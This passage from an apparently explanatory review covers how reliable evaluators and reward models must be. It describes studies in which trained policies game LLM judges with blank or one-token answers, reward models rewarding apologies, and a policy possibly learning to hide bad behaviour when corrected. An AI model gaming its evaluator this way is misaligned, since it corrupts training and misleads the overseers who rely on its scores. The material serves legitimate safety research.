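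Jones and colleagues used their forecasts to choose whether a tester looking for the riskiest query should generate many queries with a cheap model or, for the same cost, fewer with a better one. They chose the right model in 63% of 223 settings, compared with 54% for always choosing the model that won more often. Where the two models' results differed by more than a factor of 100, the forecasts were right 79% of the time. Both models generated queries independently, without learning from the target's earlier answers, so this does not show that a sample can predict the success of a search that adapts to those answers.

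More fundamentally, all of these rates depend on some distribution D. In importance sampling, an input x that D never produces has D(x) = 0, so it adds nothing to the estimate, however severe the violation. Games between copies of KataGo very rarely contain the large rings that its adversary built at will, so even an exact violation rate for ordinary games would not have shown that the adversary could win nearly every time.

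Wu and Hilton suggest choosing a distribution wide enough to give some probability to every input a model might receive in use. An attacker's inputs would then count towards the rate, but they could be extremely rare. The models in their tests had 48,262 possible tokens, so a failure that required one exact sequence of 30 tokens would have a probability of about 10⁻¹⁴⁰ under a uniform distribution. The rarest events in their tests had a probability of 10⁻⁹. Many different sequences might trigger the same failure, which would raise its probability, but a tester would have to know a good deal about the failure to say by how much.

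## When is a low violation rate enough, and when does one reachable violation matter?

A low violation rate is enough when inputs aren't selected to exploit the model's weaknesses and the remaining errors do little harm or are easy to catch. It is much less reassuring when an opponent chooses the inputs, or when developers train another system to get high scores from the model.

### Inputs that nobody aims at the model

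If a model answers N queries and each has a probability p of producing a violation, the expected number of violations is N × p. A billion queries at a rate of one in ten million give an expected 100 violations. If the violations occur independently, the actual number will usually be between 80 and 120.

Whether 100 is acceptable depends on what each one costs and how many somebody catches in time. If people or software catch a share d of them, and each of the others costs c on average, the expected loss is

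N × p × (1 − d) × c.

A hundred wrong bail decisions could put a hundred people in jail, while the same number of wrong evaluations in hobby chess analysis would do almost no harm. The consistency check itself can sometimes raise d. For example, software can get a forecasting model's probabilities for an event and its opposite, and withhold both if they don't add up to about 1. This doubles the number of model calls and catches only the errors that break this rule.

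The total number of violations can grow while the violation rate p falls. If p drops by a factor of ten and usage grows by a factor of a hundred, users get ten times as many violations. Very harmful violations can also account for most of the harm even if they are rare, so a developer needs a separate p for each level of severity. By the rule of three, showing that p is at most one in ten million takes about 30 million samples with no violations.

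### Inputs chosen by an opponent

An opponent does not draw inputs from the tester's distribution, so p drops out of the calculation. Let C be the cost of finding a violation, R the reward for each successful use, u the cost of each use, and m the number of times the opponent can use it. The attack pays if

m × (R − u) > C.

If a search costs $10,000 and finds a trick worth $50 per use, the attacker loses money if the trick works only once but breaks even after 200 uses. The developer can raise the search cost C, lower the payoff per use R, or detect the attack early enough to keep the number of uses m small.

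The ring attack on KataGo took a lot of computation to find, but a person could repeat it by hand, and it occasionally worked on other engines. Howe and colleagues' attacks on classifiers needed a new search for each input, so m was 1. Once somebody publishes a reusable method, C for everyone else falls to roughly the effort of reading about it.

A single reachable violation is a serious problem if it can be reused, if one success is worth the effort of the search, or if the first success does harm that a later patch cannot undo.

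### Training as a search

Choosing the option a model scores highest can also select for the model's errors, even when nobody intends it. Suppose a company asks a model to score 1,000 plans and adopts the one with the highest score. If the model greatly overrates one plan in 10,000, the chance that the list contains at least one such plan is 1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 9.5%, and that plan will probably get the highest score. An error rate of 0.01% per plan could therefore lead to a bad choice in nearly 10% of the company's decisions.

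Training on the scores of a reward model or another evaluator repeats this kind of selection thousands of times. If the model being trained, called the policy, happens to produce a kind of answer that the evaluator overrates, training will make it produce more of that kind of answer.

Li, Wu and Liu (2025), in *AdvJudge-Zero*, measured how often this happens. They trained a policy with half a billion parameters on 500 mathematics problems. The judge, the much larger Qwen3-30B, saw the correct solution next to each answer and replied yes or no. Each run produced 8,000 answers and counted as collapsed if the judge approved at least 200 wrong ones. They repeated the experiment with a "hardened" judge, which had received extra training on wrong answers, including some that fool judges.

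| | Original judge | Hardened judge |
|---|---|---|
| Collapsed runs, MATH problems | 5 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Collapsed runs, GSM8K problems | 3 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Wrong answers approved per run, MATH | 655 | 42 |
| Share of approved answers that were right, MATH | 52.5% | 87.9% |

The policy received no description of the judge's weaknesses. Blank answers made up 88% of the wrong answers that the original judge approved. These approvals are also consistency violations, because a blank answer cannot be right for two problems with different solutions.

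The difference between three collapses and none on GSM8K could be due to chance, which would produce a gap that large about one time in ten. But the median number of wrong approvals also fell, from 86 to 17. Ten runs without a collapse are compatible with a true collapse rate of up to 26%. With a 7-billion-parameter policy, the original judge approved 96, 164 and 191 wrong answers in three runs, so the stronger policy still exploited the judge, though less.

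Tests on two other judges did not predict whether training against them would collapse. Li and colleagues took strings that had fooled various models and gave them to each judge in place of an answer. On three of four benchmarks, at least one string fooled Omni-Judge on nearly every problem. Yet training against Omni-Judge did not collapse, because the small policy never found that weakness. The strings fooled general-verifier on fewer than 4% of problems, but all five training runs against it collapsed. It had a different weakness: it approved unfinished solutions that contained no answer.

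*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) reports a similar collapse, in which a reward model gave high scores to apologies and the policy exploited this until training broke down. The damage can be harder to notice when the policy is improving overall. *CriticHack* (2026) describes robot policies that became more successful at their task during training while one kind of failure became more common.

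### How reliable does an evaluator have to be?

Researchers at FAR.AI argue that vulnerable evaluators endanger the systems trained against them. Most plans for making an advanced "main system" safe, they say, depend on "helper" systems that train or check it. When a helper supplies the training signal, the main system can raise its score by exploiting the helper's errors. Finding such errors doesn't require a sophisticated system, since simple optimisation methods already do it. Human feedback can correct the helper, but the researchers worry that the main system will exploit the helper faster than people can respond, or will learn to fool the people too.

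Critics reply that a reward model only has to be right on average about what the current policy produces, not right on every input. If people rate fresh answers often enough, each exploit appears among the answers they see, and they can mark it down before the policy changes further. On this view, a fragile reward model just needs more human ratings, and larger models have tended to need fewer. The critics also expect most exploits to be harmless, because a policy that earns reward with nonsense makes a worse product, and its developer has a strong commercial reason to fix it early.

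The FAR.AI side accepts much of this, but they reply that the extra ratings could be too expensive if people have to correct most exploits one by one, especially once training has to teach abilities that no human has. They also fear that even a short period of rewarding bad behaviour could create something in the policy that learns to hide when later corrected. And they think current reward models lack even the local reliability the critics ask for.

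Some theory supports one of the critics' points, that an evaluator's errors can be harmless. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of an evaluator that adds the same constant to every true score. Every score is wrong, but the ranking is still correct, so picking the highest-scoring answer is safe. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) shows that underrating mediocre answers can even speed up training, because a policy can otherwise get stuck on them. Whether an error is harmful depends on the policy and the training method as well as the evaluator.

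Li and colleagues' results partly support both sides. Omni-Judge had a glaring weakness that did no harm in training, as the critics would expect. But a small policy with no hostile intent found other judges' weaknesses within 500 training steps. The judges stayed fixed throughout, so the experiment doesn't test the frequent correction that the critics rely on.

### Optimisation strength

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how far a policy can safely be pushed. They let a large reward model stand in for human judgement and trained smaller ones to imitate it. As a policy trained on a smaller model's scores, its true score first rose and then fell. The true gain roughly followed

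R(d) = d × (α − β ln d),

where α and β are constants fitted to the data and d is the square root of the policy's drift. Drift here means the KL divergence, a standard measure of how much the probabilities of the policy's answers have changed since training began. Larger reward models, and those with more training data, gave better true scores. A policy of 6 billion parameters reached its peak at almost the same drift as one of 1.2 billion, so a larger policy did not exploit the reward model sooner.

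A better evaluator can lose its advantage once developers train policies on its scores. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes reward models that reason before scoring, which consistently beat simpler ones on validation data. When developers used them to train policies, that advantage shrank and often reversed.

Developers often limit drift with a penalty, but a small drift can still make a rare failure common. If a policy gives a certain bad answer with probability p before training and q afterwards, its drift is at least

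q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)).

A drift of about 1.06 raises a failure's rate from one in a million to one in ten, and a drift of 1.75 raises it from one in a billion to one in ten. Reaching the same rate from a starting point a thousand times rarer therefore takes less than twice the drift.

These are minimum values, and a real method may far exceed them. Picking the best of 1,000 answers produces a drift of about 5.9, but it cannot make any answer more than 1,000 times as likely, so a one-in-a-million failure stays below one in a thousand. Gao and colleagues warn against using drift to compare different methods for similar reasons. In their experiments, a drift penalty worked like stopping early, preventing some of the later damage without improving the true score at a given drift.

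### Frequency of correction

Suppose developers divide the distance d into k equal stages and retrain the reward model on fresh ratings before each one. If every stage follows the same formula and the gains add up, the total is

d × (α − β ln d + β ln k).

At a fixed distance, the benefit grows only with the logarithm of k, the number of rounds, so going from four rounds to sixteen adds as much as going from one to four. But the distance at which the true score peaks grows in proportion to k. If the assumptions held, enough correction would let a policy improve greatly without a reliable evaluator, much as the critics say.

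Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four rounds of RLHF on small models. Exploitation of the reward model decreased from round to round, but the gains tailed off after three rounds for most methods, and a little exploitation remained after four. Keeping the ratings from all earlier rounds helped a great deal. Policies that carried on from the previous round often failed to recover from early exploitation, while restarting from the original policy was safer but limited improvement. The failure to recover gives some support to FAR.AI's worry that bad behaviour can persist after correction. The ratings came from a larger reward model, so the experiment doesn't test what happens when a policy has learned to fool human raters.

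Corrections also have to arrive in time. In Li and colleagues' MATH runs with the original judge, the average number of wrong approvals passed 200 near step 200, after about 3,200 answers, so ratings collected only at the end would have come too late.

### Shared flaws

Adding a second evaluator helps only if it has different weaknesses. If two evaluators each approve 1% of wrong answers and their errors are independent, both approve only 0.01%. If they have the same flaw, both still approve the same 1%, and training can steer the policy towards those answers.

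Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested many LLM judges after one of their training runs collapsed into producing empty openers such as "Solution". They gave the judges ten contentless replies, including single punctuation marks, to questions from many subjects.

| Judge | Average approval | Highest for any reply |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3-70B | 66.2% | 79.7% |
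| Qwen2.5-72B | 51.4% | 70.5% |
| GPT-4o | 10.4% | 28.9% |
| o1 | 0.9% | 3.4% |
| Claude 4 | 0.7% | 4.1% |

Judges from different companies wrongly approved the same replies, so they partly share the flaw, but the strongest judges did so far less often. Zhao and colleagues also report that larger judges were often more vulnerable, so size alone cannot explain the low rates. All five models are now old, and testing ten fixed replies is a weak search, so these low rates do not show that a policy trained against o1 or Claude 4 would find no replies that the judge wrongly approves.

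### What a test report should state

A violation rate or a failed search is useful only to a reader who knows how the tester obtained it. Which details matter depends on who or what will choose the model's inputs.

| | Ordinary use | An opponent | Training against the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distribution or input set | Source and date of the sampled queries | Every input the opponent may submit | The policy's own answers at several stages of training |
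| Severity threshold | Smallest gap that costs a user something | Smallest gap an opponent can profit from | Smallest gap that changes which answer gets the higher score |
| Search method | Random draws | Each attack tried, what access it had, and whether it adapted to this model | The training method itself, with any limit on drift |
| Budget | Number of draws, with the upper bound on the rate | Calls, computation and working hours, including failed attempts | Steps, drift, number of runs, and time between corrections |

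When an evaluator is used for training, the threshold applies to how much more it overrates one answer than another to the same question, because overrating both equally does no harm. When the model faces an opponent, the report should also cover whether a violation found on one input works on others, since that determines how often someone can reuse it.

The search budget matters most when a search finds few violations. After nine rounds of defensive training, KataGo with enough look-ahead seemed nearly safe against a lightly trained adversary, but it still often lost to one with more training.
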